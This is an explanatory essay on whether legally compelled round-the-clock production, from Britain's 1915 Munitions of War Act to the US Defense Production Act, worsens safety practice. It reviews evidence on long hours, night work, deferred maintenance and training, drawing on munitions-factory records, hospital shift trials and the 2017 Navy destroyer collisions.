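# Whether Compelled Continuous Production Degrades Safety Practice in High-Stakes Technology

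## What compelled continuous production is and how its effect on safety is measured

Compelled continuous production is work that a government requires a producer to carry on day and night and that the producer cannot lawfully or practically refuse. Governments have demanded it mainly in wars and emergencies, sometimes from industries in which one mistake can kill many people, such as explosives and nuclear materials. The question is whether such an order makes safety practice worse. Safety practice is what an organisation does to prevent harm by inspecting, testing, training, reporting faults, and stopping when something is wrong. The question now arises for artificial intelligence because AI developers have several times stopped training models for safety reasons, and in 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on production for national defence,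 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### Forms of compulsion

"Compelled" production covers several arrangements that take different things away from the producer. Under state ownership and command, as in the Soviet Union, the government runs the plant and the manager answers to the ministry that wrote the plan. A manager who wants to slow production has no contract to renegotiate, so he has to persuade a superior who may also oversee the inspectors.

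A priority order leaves the plant privately owned. The firm must accept the government's order and fill it before other customers' orders, but it still decides how to run the line and can close for repairs if it can still deliver on time.

Sometimes the government sets only an output or a deadline and leaves the method to the producer. Managers are then under pressure to cut whatever they can without missing the target, and safety work is often the easiest thing to cut because nobody immediately notices its absence.

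Some laws compel the workers themselves by binding them to jobs or hours. When workers can leave a dangerous factory, its owner has to make it safer or pay them more to stay. A law that keeps them there weakens that pressure on the owner.

A ban on stopping is the narrowest form of compelled continuous production and the one most directly related to safety, since stopping is often the safe thing to do. The 2020 US order on meatpacking plants came close to such a ban.

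### The Munitions of War Act 1915

Britain combined several of these forms in the Munitions of War Act, which Parliament passed in July 1915 after the army ran short of shells. Earlier emergency law had let the government use private factories. The new Act went further and was meant to secure "continuous work, and the largest possible production", as Fyfe (1917), a Glasgow judge who chaired munitions tribunals, wrote in the handbook *Employers and Workmen*.

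The Minister of Munitions could declare any works that made munitions a "controlled establishment". The owner kept the business, but the Exchequer took all profit above a ceiling set one fifth higher than the average profit of the last two pre-war years. An owner at the ceiling gained little from making more shells, unless the ministry's rules made an allowance for his increased output. A decline in safety at such a works would therefore be hard to explain by the profit motive alone.

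Control also suspended any "rule, practice, or custom not having the force of law" that tended to restrict production or employment. Urging a colleague to keep to such a custom became an offence. If it was unclear whether a custom restricted output, the Board of Trade or an arbitration tribunal made the final decision. Safety duties under the factory statutes had the force of law and stayed in place, and Fyfe reminds employers of women that no ministerial order released them from those duties. But a shop's custom of limiting how many machines one person minded, however sensible, could be suspended if the Board found that it held back production.

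Strikes and lock-outs became offences unless someone had reported the dispute to the Board of Trade and 21 days had passed without the Board referring it for settlement. An amendment of January 1916 then required the Board to refer, within those 21 days, any genuine dispute between an employer and his workers that it had failed to settle, which left almost no room for a lawful strike. The ban covered disputes about hours and conditions as well as pay, so as worded it applied even to a walkout over dangerous work. Strikes still continued throughout the war, according to *Munitions of War Act 1915*, a short history on the UK Parliament's website.

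The Act kept workers in their jobs through the leaving certificate. An employer committed an offence if he hired anyone who had done munitions work in a covered establishment within the previous six weeks, unless that person had a certificate from the last employer, or from a munitions tribunal, saying he was free to go. The penalty fell on the new employer, which was enough to hold workers because hardly anyone would risk hiring one without a certificate. Dr Addison, answering for the ministry, told Parliament that the rule applied only to people engaged on munitions work, and only in establishments that the minister had brought under it by order (Hansard, 1916). A worker whose employer refused a certificate could go to a tribunal, which considered where he could best serve the country.

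A worker who had no chance to earn his usual wages for more than two working days became entitled to a certificate at once. The appeal judges applied this rule even when the works had closed for a long repair after machinery broke down. An employer short of skilled men therefore had a reason to limit repair stops to two days or find his workers other work at full wages. A law can thus discourage stopping production without forbidding it, even though this rule was meant only to protect workers from being stranded without pay. Whether managers did hurry repairs because of it is a separate question.

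### The Defense Production Act

The DPA now gives the government power over firms but little over their workers. The original act had seven titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors US federal spending. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, which ended the powers to requisition property, set wages and prices, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. Titles I, III and VII remain.

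Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president compel a firm to accept federal contracts for materials and services and to put them ahead of its other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president must deem this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". According to the Service, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that meeting the need in any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. During the COVID-19 pandemic, presidents used the DPA to prioritise vaccine-related contracts, among other things. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

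Title III lets the government fund firms that expand supply, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. The Straits Times article *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that President Trump invoked the act for oil production and refining on 22 October 2026. This opened the way to federal funding, but he did not order any company to pump more. A headline that a president has "invoked the DPA" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the government has compelled any company to produce.

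Title VII contains the act's definitions, its expiry date, the authority for voluntary agreements with industry, a reserve of executives whom the government can call into service, and a liability shield for firms that comply with orders. Most of the act has always needed renewal by Congress to stay in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the expiry date as 30 September 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move it to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap funding law running to 11 December took effect in early September, and the October action on oil indicates that the powers survived.

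The British Act of 1915 thus gave the government more power than the DPA now gives a president. It regulated firms, shop-floor customs, strikes and workers' right to change jobs. Findings from British munitions works reflect the combined effect of these controls, so they apply only partly to a firm that has to fill a priority order with workers who are free to quit.

### Two distinctions

Continuous production runs day and night with no scheduled stop. Accelerated production must yield more in a given time or finish by an earlier date. Work is often both, but it can be either one alone, and the dangers differ. A blast furnace that runs around the clock for years at its designed rate is continuous but not accelerated. Its crew has to cope with night work and has few chances to repair it. A shipyard that has to launch a ship in eight months instead of twelve but closes every night is only accelerated.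 It can repair its cranes every evening but may skip tests to make the date.

Safety practice is also distinct from the safety outcome, which is the harm that occurs, such as injuries, deaths, releases or failed products. If a chemical plant stops testing its relief valves and nothing happens for three years, its practice has worsened without changing its outcome. Another plant may do every inspection on schedule and still have a worker killed because of a crack too small for its instruments to find.

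Accident counts are least reliable as a measure of safety when the accidents are rare disasters. Suppose a factory has a one in a thousand chance of a major explosion each year, and an order to keep producing raises that to one in a hundred. The probability of no explosion during a four-year war is still 0.99 to the fourth power, or about 96 per cent. Nearly every such factory would get through the war without an explosion, and its manager would believe that the order had done no harm. Hurried work also leaves latent defects, which are faults in equipment, procedure or skill that have not yet caused an accident. Some of the damage may therefore appear only after the order ends, and a study that counts accidents only while the order is in force would miss it.

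### Counts, rates and other traps

More work brings more accidents even if the work becomes no more dangerous, so investigators divide the number of accidents by exposure, the amount of hazardous activity. If an order tripled the hours worked at a factory and injuries doubled, injuries per hour would fall by a third.

| | Before the order | Under the order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries in a year | 30 | 60 | doubled |
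| Hours worked | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | tripled |
| Injuries per million hours | 30 | 20 | down by a third |
| Workers | 500 | 1,000 | doubled |
| Injuries per 100 workers | 6 | 6 | none |

If injuries double while total hours worked triple, the injury rate per hour falls by a third. A newspaper could truthfully report that injuries had doubled under the order, and the ministry could truthfully reply that injuries per hour had fallen by a third. The union could add that a worker's chance of injury over the year was unchanged, since each person now worked 3,000 hours instead of 2,000. Of these figures, the rate per hour is the closest measure of safety practice, though still a rough one. For people living beside an explosives works, the number of explosions is what matters, and it can rise even as the rate per tonne falls if output has grown tenfold.

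Even a good rate has to be compared with what would have happened without the order. This is difficult because governments compel production when demand is already urgent, and a firm with a full order book or a patriotic workforce might have started night shifts anyway. Production pressure is any push for output that competes with safety work for time, money or attention, and it can come from markets as well as governments. Isolating the effect of compulsion would require comparing compelled firms with firms that worked equally hard by choice. Most of the evidence on long hours or skipped maintenance does not make this comparison, so it measures the effect of the pace regardless of who set it.

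Studying only disasters cannot show whether rushed schedules make them more likely, because we also need to know how common rushed schedules are among factories that had no disaster. Suppose inquiries into ten factory explosions find that eight of the factories had rushed schedules. If 80 per cent of all factories had rushed schedules, the rushed factories exploded at the same rate as the others. If only 20 per cent did, the rushed factories exploded at sixteen times the rate of the others.

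Orders also bring other changes. The British Act came with "dilution", which meant giving semi-skilled men, unskilled men and women work that only skilled men had done before, and new munitions works introduced unfamiliar processes. If experienced workers have 10 injuries per million hours and newcomers have 30, raising the newcomers' share of hours from a tenth to half raises the factory's overall rate from 12 to 20, even though neither group has become less careful. Whether to count that rise against the order depends partly on what one wants to know. The rise is a real harm of expanding in a hurry, but it is not evidence that long hours or the loss of the right to stop caused the additional injuries, and a government that compelled production without bringing in new people might avoid it.

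Reporting is itself part of safety practice and can weaken under pressure. If true injuries double from 20 to 40 while the share reported falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the accident book shows 16 in both years. The record may even improve as practice gets worse. Deaths and explosions are more reliable evidence because they are much harder to hide than cuts and near misses, but they are so few that chance alone can produce large swings.

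### Which evidence deserves most weight

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence about cause of any kind of study relevant to this question. Investigators randomly assign people or teams to conditions such as long or short shifts, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. They cannot randomly assign whole industries to government compulsion, so trials can test only components of it, such as shift length, and usually in settings like hospitals, where the hazards are different from a factory explosion.

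A case-crossover study compares each injured person with himself or herself at another time. The investigator asks whether the person worked a long shift just before the accident, and whether they did so before an ordinary day, such as one a week earlier. Only people whose two answers differ count toward the estimate. If 30 people worked a long shift before the accident but not before the ordinary day, and 15 did the reverse, the estimated odds of an accident are twice as high after a long shift (30 divided by 15). A person's skill, age and temperament hardly change within a week, so they cannot explain the result. But a rush job could explain it, if it both lengthened the shift and made the task more dangerous.

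A natural experiment uses a rule that applies to some producers and not others for reasons unrelated to their safety. This design can measure the effect of compulsion itself, which trials cannot, and a well-chosen natural experiment may deserve more trust than a weak case-crossover study. If the injury rate rises from 10 to 14 in plants under the rule and from 10 to 12 in the rest, the extra 2 is the estimate of the rule's effect, provided that both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is often doubtful. The leaving-certificate rule covered only some munitions works, but the minister chose which, presumably taking into account how urgent their work was.

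Official inquiries are the weakest evidence of how large an effect is, but for some purposes they are the strongest evidence available. Their members can often demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so they learn who knew about a defect, who wanted to stop and who overruled them, none of which appears in injury rates. However, each inquiry studies one case, chosen because it ended badly, and its members already know the outcome. They can establish that a schedule led managers to cancel a test, but not how often such schedules do so elsewhere.

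Compulsion could make safety practice worse in four ways. Long hours and night work tire people, so they make more errors and notice fewer of other people's. Work that never stops leaves no time for maintenance, inspection and training, so latent defects build up. Output targets give managers and workers a reason to accept defects they know about and keep quiet about new ones. Finally, an order to keep producing can override stop-work authority, the recognised power of a worker, manager or firm to halt an operation on safety grounds, when someone has seen a danger and wants to use that power.

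## Long hours, night work and error

When a government orders a plant to run day and night, the plant's managers must find the extra labour. They can recruit more crews or lengthen existing crews' shifts, and lengthening shifts is quicker when workers are scarce. Longer shifts put tired people in charge of dangerous equipment, some of them at hours when they would normally be asleep.

### How a long shift leads to an error

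A small group of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, acts as the body's master clock. Light sets this clock, which regulates the daily cycle of sleep and alertness, as Garde, Begtrup and colleagues explain in *How to schedule night shift work* (2020). People who start working nights still have a clock set for the day, so they have to concentrate when their bodies are preparing for sleep. Very few permanent night workers ever adjust completely.

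A night worker goes to bed in the morning, when his body clock is waking him. Daytime sleep is shorter than night sleep and more likely to end early, so he starts his next shift already short of sleep. Long shifts can also deprive day workers of sleep, because 12 hours at work leave only 12 for travelling, eating, looking after a family and sleeping. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* (Scott-Marshall, 2024) cites a survey of 175 American nurses who slept an average of 5.5 hours between 12-hour shifts.

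Attention also declines with time since the last rest. Tucker and colleagues counted injuries at an engineering plant where workers had a break after every two hours of work. Injuries were twice as frequent in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one (Folkard and Lombardi, 2006, *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries*). The pattern was the same by day and by night.

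By four in the morning on his fourth long night shift, a worker may be short of sleep, many hours into his task and working when his body expects sleep. He reacts more slowly, his attention lapses and his judgement suffers. He may put his hand into a moving machine or misread a gauge, but usually only the first is recorded. He is also less likely to notice a colleague's mistake, which matters in hazardous plants because they rely on people checking each other's work.

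Sleepiness does not fully explain injuries on night shifts, though. Night workers are sleepiest on their first night, according to Garde and colleagues, yet industrial injuries are most frequent on the fourth. Folkard, Lombardi and Tucker (2005), in *Shiftwork*, also noted that some accident trends do not match those expected from sleepiness alone. A manager therefore can't judge how dangerous a rota is just by asking the crew how tired they feel.

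### How much the risk rises

Even if nobody got tired, a 12-hour shift would have 50 per cent more injuries than an 8-hour one, so only a rise in the risk per hour is evidence of fatigue. Many published figures instead measure the risk per worker or per shift.

Folkard and Lombardi estimated the risk of injury in each hour of a shift by combining four sets of data on injuries and time on duty, three of them from national accident statistics in Sweden and Germany. The risk varied little until about the ninth hour and then climbed steeply. Averaged over the whole shift, the hourly risk was 13 per cent higher on a 10-hour shift than on an 8-hour one, and 27.5 per cent higher on a 12-hour shift. Because a 12-hour shift is also 1.5 times as long as an 8-hour one, a worker's chance of injury over the whole shift is about 1.9 times as high (1.5 × 1.275).

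American survey data also link long hours to injury. In *The impact of overtime and long work hours on occupational injuries* (2005), Dembe and colleagues followed the job histories of 10,793 people between 1987 and 2000. After adjusting for age, gender, occupation, industry and region, they found a 37 per cent higher rate of injury or illness in jobs with workdays of at least 12 hours, and a 23 per cent higher rate in jobs with weeks of at least 60 hours. They measured rates per 100 worker-years of accumulated working time and concluded that the extra time spent at work did not explain the difference.

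A stricter review produced a less certain result. In *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021) selected 22 studies, mostly of health workers, from more than 10,000 records. From only three studies, they estimated that working more than 12 hours a day raised the risk of an accident, near miss or injury by a factor of 1.24 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.40). When they added five studies with a high risk of bias, the estimate stayed at 1.24 but the interval widened to 0.85 to 1.81, which includes the possibility of no effect.

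For weeks of more than 55 hours, Matre and colleagues again found that risk was higher by a factor of 1.24 (0.98 to 1.57), based on four studies. Adding a fifth study raised the factor to 1.42 (1.06 to 1.91). They found little or no increase for weeks of 41 to 54 hours, and rated the certainty of nearly all these results as low. The pooled studies used different denominators, so the 1.24 cannot be read strictly as a risk per hour or per worker.

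*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* (Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues, 2020), one of the pooled studies, used payroll records for 18,700 injured Finnish hospital employees. Its case-crossover design compared the day of each person's injury with the same weekday one to four weeks earlier. The odds of injury were 1.23 times as high on days with a shift of 12 hours or more (1.06 to 1.42). This ratio measures risk per workday. If the usual shift lasted about eight hours and every hour were equally dangerous, the ratio for injuries at work would be about 1.5. Including commuting injuries, which made up 29 per cent of the total and do not increase with shift length, would lower the expected ratio to about 1.36. The observed ratio is lower still, so the study shows that long shifts injure more people but gives no sign that each hour became more dangerous.

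The evidence on night work differs by industry. Folkard and Lombardi pooled data from coal mines and factories on 8-hour shifts and found that the risk was 15 per cent higher on the afternoon shift than on the morning shift, and 28 per cent higher on the night shift. Because the shifts were equally long, these increases are the same per hour as per shift. The risk also rose over successive shifts. By the fourth night it was 36 per cent higher than on the first, compared with a 17 per cent rise over four day shifts.

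In the Finnish hospitals, the odds of injury per workday were no higher during night shifts (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.88 to 1.08), but they were 1.33 times as high on a workday after a night shift (1.17 to 1.52). Härmä and colleagues suggest that hospital work is lighter at night because most patients are asleep. Work on a munitions line running at full speed all night does not get lighter, so the factory figures are the better guide to continuous production.

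Accident records can also understate the danger of night work. Folkard and Lombardi describe an engineering company that recorded far fewer injuries at night. During the day a nurse treated injured workers in a clinic, but at night the clinic was closed and the security guards at the gate gave first aid. Workers probably did not bother to report small injuries to the guards.

A short gap between shifts may add to the risk of injury. Garde and colleagues cite a cohort of Danish hospital workers whose risk was 24 per cent higher after 12 to 14 hours off than after 15 to 17, and 36 per cent higher after 6 to 8. These figures describe the risk to a worker, not the risk per hour. Härmä and colleagues found no significant effect of gaps under 11 hours, but very few of the injuries they studied followed such a gap.

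Weekly hours alone are a poor guide to risk, because shift length, night work and successive shifts all affect it. Folkard and Lombardi modelled several 48-hour schedules and compared each with five 8-hour days. They estimated that the average hourly risk was 3 per cent higher for six 8-hour day shifts, 25 per cent higher for four 12-hour day shifts, and 55 per cent higher for four 12-hour nights. Frequent breaks could offset much of the difference, although that part of the model relied on Tucker and colleagues' study of a single engineering plant.

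Nearly all these injuries were minor. Writers on fatigue often point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal happened in the early hours, and Folkard and Lombardi note that investigators partly blamed fatigue or human error for each. But a list of famous cases can't show how much more likely a disaster is at night.

### Hours, output and accidents in British munitions factories

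The British government suspended its limits on working hours in war plants in 1914. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reports that men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week after that, and a few worked more than 100. In September 1915, two months after the Munitions of War Act, the Ministry of Munitions set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise it on fatigue and hours. In the first half of 1916, most of the 1,326 women surveyed in munitions factories were still working more than 60 hours a week.

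The Committee sent investigators into the factories to record hours and output. One of them, the Oxford physiologist H. M. Vernon, studied 100 women doing moderately heavy work for 60 hours a week. He concluded that they could produce as much in 56 hours or fewer. The Committee also judged that working Sundays as a seventh day did not increase output, except over short periods.

In January 1916 the Committee recommended an average of no more than 65 to 67 hours a week for men and a maximum of 60 for women, girls and boys. The Home Office accepted these limits and issued a general order applying them in September. The Committee's final report of April 1918 called the limits too long and advised further cuts, again arguing that output would not fall. Britain shortened hours during the war because its investigators believed that the longest hours added almost nothing to output.

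The Stanford economist John Pencavel tested that belief a century later with 122 weekly observations from the Committee's records. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* gives his estimates. In weeks below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. From 49 hours upward, a 1 per cent increase in hours raised output by about 0.17 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from zero. At that rate, working 70 hours instead of 49, an increase of 43 per cent, raises output by about 6 per cent. If each hour stayed equally dangerous, injuries per shell produced would rise by about a third.

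The records are limited because nobody assigned the hours at random, and some short weeks came from holidays, illness or a shortage of materials. A modern study of call-centre workers found no threshold, and 1 per cent more daily hours was associated with about 0.9 per cent more calls. Both results may be right, since answering calls for a few more hours is far lighter work than making shells for 70 hours a week. Pencavel returned to the munitions data in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016) to examine whether a long week also lowers output the following week by leaving workers too little time to recover.

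Vernon also studied about 50,000 accidents at four factories with more than 15,000 workers, according to *Why Accidents Occur* (1918), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. He judged that fatigue caused many accidents among women, particularly in factories with a 12-hour day, but few among men. He thought women's workdays would have to be limited to nine hours for them to avoid fatigue as well as men did on twelve.

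He gave more weight to speed. He estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the pace of work could raise accidents by 50 to 100 per cent in most factories. Tired women slowed down towards the end of the day, and had fewer accidents as they did. Fatigue made workers clumsier, which raised the risk of accidents, but also slower, which lowered it. This suggests that long hours are most dangerous when tired people have to keep working at full speed to meet a quota, as they may have to under a wartime order.

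The munitions evidence on night work concerns output more than accidents. Workers who alternated between weeks of days and weeks of nights produced as much at night as by day. Women who stayed on nights permanently produced much less, and the Committee thought they never slept enough. Explosions destroyed parts of munitions works at Faversham in 1916, Silvertown in 1917 and Chilwell in 1918, but none of these records of output, cut fingers and eye injuries can show whether long hours made such explosions more likely.

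Factory accidents rose again in the Second World War. The Industrial Health Research Board, which continued the Committee's research, found more accidents among workers who were inexperienced, working at high speed or tired by long hours, according to The Spectator's *Accidents in Factories* (1942). Wartime expansion led to all three conditions at the same time.

### Hospital trials of shorter shifts

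Hospitals offer better evidence about cause, because researchers there have been able to assign schedules. American doctors in training have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more. In 2004 Landrigan and colleagues compared this schedule in intensive care with one with shorter shifts. Scott-Marshall reports that interns on the traditional schedule slept 5.8 hours less a week and made 35.9 per cent more serious medical errors. A separate survey of 2,737 interns found that their odds of crashing a car after a shift were 2.3 times as high if the shift had lasted 24 hours or more.

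Later, larger trials did not confirm that shorter shifts protect patients. The FIRST trial (Bilimoria et al., 2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to standard or flexible rules on working hours. The flexible rules removed the limits on shift length and the required rest between shifts, but kept the weekly average at 80 hours or less. Under the flexible rules, 9.1 per cent of patients died or had serious complications, compared with 9.0 per cent under the standard rules.

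The iCOMPARE trial made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes. Silber and colleagues reported in 2019 that flexible shifts had not increased deaths within 30 days by more than a small margin set in advance. Both trials measured the risk per patient, not the doctor's own risk per hour.

The ROSTERS trial, which Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020, found that doctors made more serious errors when their shifts were shortened. Six paediatric intensive care units replaced shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of at most 16 hours. Doctors made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts, compared with 79.0 on the long ones. However, they also looked after an average of 8.8 patients at a time instead of 6.7, and the increase in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor. The hospitals had shortened the shifts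 without adding enough doctors, and the heavier workload apparently outweighed the benefit of the extra rest.

Handovers may explain some of the null results. Shorter shifts leave doctors better rested, but they also mean more handovers, in which patients pass to a doctor who knows them less well and details get lost. Surgical trainees under the flexible rules in FIRST, which allowed longer shifts, were less likely to leave during an operation or hand over a patient with an active problem.

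FIRST and iCOMPARE also compared fairly similar amounts of work. In each trial, both groups of doctors had the same 80-hour weekly limit, and doctors in iCOMPARE slept about seven hours a day under either set of rules. The trials are therefore good evidence that dividing 80 hours into shorter shifts need not help patients. They did not test an 84-hour week with no day off, and patient deaths are an insensitive measure of one doctor's errors when a whole team cares for each patient.

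### One plant with two rotas

Suppose a chemical plant needs 100 people on site at every hour of the year. It can use two crews working 12 hours a day or three crews working 8 hours a day, with every crew working seven days a week. Total exposure and total night work are the same under both rotas, because each keeps 100 people on site day and night. Assume that the 8-hour crews have 40 injuries a year, and that Folkard and Lombardi's 27.5 per cent increase in hourly risk applies to the 12-hour crews.

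| | Two 12-hour crews | Three 8-hour crews |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200 | 300 |
| Hours per worker each week | 84 | 56 |
| Worker-hours in a year | 876,000 | 876,000 |
| Injuries in a year | 51 | 40 |
| Injuries per 100 workers | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Handovers in a year | 730 | 1,095 |

The plant has 27.5 per cent more injuries under the 12-hour rota, but each worker's risk nearly doubles because fewer people share the hours. The true gap may be larger, because 12-hour workers have only 12 hours between shifts instead of 16 and never get a day off. The estimate also draws on ordinary working weeks, not 84-hour ones. In a survey of American doctors in training, a doctor's own risk was 1.78 times as high in weeks above 80 hours, though Matre and colleagues rated the survey at high risk of bias.

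Even the 8-hour rota requires 56 hours of work a week, with no days off. A fourth crew would reduce the average to 42 hours and give everyone days off. Garde and colleagues recommend at most three night shifts in a row, each no longer than nine hours, and at least 11 hours between shifts. A plant with enough staff can meet all of these limits while running continuously.

Those people are hard to find. If the third crew consists of newcomers with three times the injury rate of experienced workers, the 8-hour rota has about 67 injuries in its first year, compared with 51 under the 12-hour rota. The two rotas have the same number of injuries when the newcomers' rate is about 1.8 times the experienced rate. A rushed switch to shorter shifts can therefore increase accidents for a while, and the extra handovers can cause more if crews do them badly. The switch could still be worth making, because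 newcomers become safer as they learn, while crews who stay on 12-hour shifts remain just as tired.

A government in a hurry tends to look at the number of workers it needs now, and two crews on 12-hour shifts can cover the same hours as three on 8-hour shifts. According to a complaint in the *Woman Worker* that Pencavel cites, the Ministry of Munitions let a Vickers factory at Erith and a national factory at Huddersfield change from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts before the Battle of the Somme in 1916.

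### Compelled and chosen overtime

The effect of compulsion itself is much less certain than the effect of long hours. Beckers and colleagues surveyed 1,612 full-time Dutch employees for *Voluntary or involuntary?* (2008). People who worked overtime against their will and without reward reported relatively high fatigue and low satisfaction. Those who chose their overtime were not unusually tired, even when it was unrewarded. But a survey at one point in time cannot show whether involuntary overtime caused the fatigue, since exhausted people may be less willing to stay late. The survey also did not measure accidents.

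Injury data on mandatory overtime are scarce. Scott-Marshall cites a survey of 738 nurses in which those with mandatory overtime had 2.44 times the odds of injuring themselves with a needle or other sharp object. The survey compared nurses with and without mandatory overtime, not injury rates during overtime and regular hours. Hospitals that force nurses to stay late are probably also short of staff, so the nurses may have been hurrying as well as tired. It also did not compare nurses who chose to work long hours with nurses who were ordered to work the same hours.

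There is still good reason to expect compelled hours to be more dangerous, because people who volunteer for long hours tend to cope well with them. Folkard and Lombardi describe a survey of more than 2,000 British aircraft engineers in which those who worked longer hours had fewer cardiovascular symptoms, probably because the fittest had chosen the longest hours. *Associations between shift work characteristics and work-related accidents and dozing off* gives the same possible explanation for finding no more accidents among health workers with frequent night shifts, even though they dozed off more often.

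Compulsory overtime removes this selection. Suppose 80 of a factory's 100 workers would have 10 injuries per million hours on long shifts, and the other 20 would have 30. If overtime is voluntary and the 20 decline it, the overtime injury rate is 10. If everyone has to stay, the rate rises to 14. Studies of workers who could refuse long hours may therefore underestimate the injury rate when overtime is compulsory. Workers who are compelled to stay also can't go home early after a bad night's sleep, when they are most likely to make a mistake.

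But choice does not always protect workers. Most of the munitions workers Pencavel studied were paid by the piece, so a worker free to set her own hours had a reason to work past the point of exhaustion. The state could prevent such overwork as well as cause it. In 1916 the British government used the leaving certificate to keep workers in their jobs while the Home Office ordered their employers to shorten the week.

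## Maintenance, inspection and training when work never stops

Extra crews can give tired workers a rest, but they do not create time to repair a machine that never stops. Running wears equipment out, and many repairs require shutting it down and opening it up. Crews also need time away from production to inspect equipment that still works and to practise for emergencies. If a plant has no spare equipment or people, every hour spent on these tasks reduces its output.

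### Latent defects as a stock

The latent defects in a plant rise and fall like the water in a bath. Running the plant adds defects as seals wear, bolts loosen and gauges drift, and maintenance removes them. The two compete for the same hours:

next week's defects = this week's defects + (a × running hours) − (b × maintenance hours)

Here a is the number of defects that an hour of running causes, and b is the number that an hour of maintenance removes.

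Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1 defects added per hour of running and b is 2 defects removed per hour of maintenance. If the plant runs for 160 of the week's 168 hours and stops for maintenance for the other 8, running adds 16 defects and maintenance removes 16, so the stock of defects stays level. Then suppose the government orders the plant to run without a break, and the manager keeps only 2 hours a week for repairs he can't avoid.

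| | 160 hours running, 8 of maintenance | 166 hours running, 2 of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Defects added each week | 16 | 16.6 |
| Defects removed each week | 16 | 4 |
| Weekly change | 0 | +12.6 |
| Running hours in a year | 8,320 | 8,632 |
| Defects after a year, starting from 100 | 100 | 755 |

Output rises by less than 4 per cent, and the ministry sees the gain in the first week. Defects double in eight weeks, but the manager has cut inspection, among other things, and without it nobody notices the increase.

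The extra output also lasts only until the plant catches up on repairs. After a year, the plant has run for 312 more hours than it would have on the old schedule. To remove the extra 655 defects, it must stop for about 328 hours. On the old schedule it would have run for 312 of those hours, so the stoppage cancels the whole gain.

In a real plant, postponing maintenance can add work, because a worn part that breaks can damage the parts around it, and the repair then takes longer than a planned replacement would have. Defects can also combine, since many accidents need two faults at once, such as a leak and a dead alarm. Doubling the number of defects from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900, although most pairs are harmless.

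Safety equipment stands idle until an emergency, so its defects are especially hard to notice and can last for years if nobody tests it. At the Savannah River Site, a former weapons-production site in South Carolina, radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed work box. The extinguisher failed to put the fire out and released its chemicals into the room, according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*.

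A plant also loses skill over time as crews forget procedures they don't practise and experienced people leave, so training has to keep replacing it.

### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how organisations get stuck in this position, which it calls the "capability trap". It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to semiconductors. In this account, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning the usable product made per hour. Capability decays unless people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement. Skipping that work leaves more hours for production, so output rises at once, while capability falls only later.

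Suppose a crew spends 36 hours a week on production and 4 on upkeep, and makes 100 parts an hour, or 3,600 a week. If it drops the upkeep, it makes 4,000 parts in the first week. If capability then falls by 2 per cent a week, output drops below 3,600 in the seventh week and keeps falling. Managers respond to the shortfall by pressing for more production hours, which leaves even less time for upkeep.

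Managers often miss the cause because the decline begins long after the decision. Repenning and Sterman give the example of managers who need six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two hours by shortening their breaks and the other four by skipping training and maintenance. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude that the workers had been slacking, so they apply more pressure next time. A ministry that sees only the output figures is even more likely to make this mistake.

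The chemical company Du Pont discovered in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did. Yet its plants were available for production 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace the problem to cost cuts of the kind that began after the 1973 oil crisis. Managers cut planned maintenance, breakdowns multiplied, and mechanics had to spend their time on emergency repairs. At plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7 per cent. The plants were not chosen at random, so the better-run ones may have joined first.

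The study concerns commercial pressure and mostly measures cost and output, so it bears on compelled production only indirectly. But the trap would be harder to escape under compulsion. A plant has to take working equipment out of service for maintenance, so output falls before it recovers. A commercial owner can decide to accept that loss, but a manager under orders to keep producing might need permission from officials whose figures seem to show that skipping maintenance worked.

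### The 2017 Navy collisions

Warship crews produce no goods, but they work under orders they can't decline. In June 2017 the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, killing seven sailors, VOA reported. On 21 August another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. John Pendleton of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified on the state of the fleet that September.

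*Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017) reports that the Navy had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 but still kept about 100 deployed overseas, so each ship had to deploy more. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States had 26 per cent of their planned schedule set aside for training, while those based in Japan, including the two that collided, had none. Their crews trained under way or in the short gaps between voyages, which Navy staff called a "train on the margins" approach.

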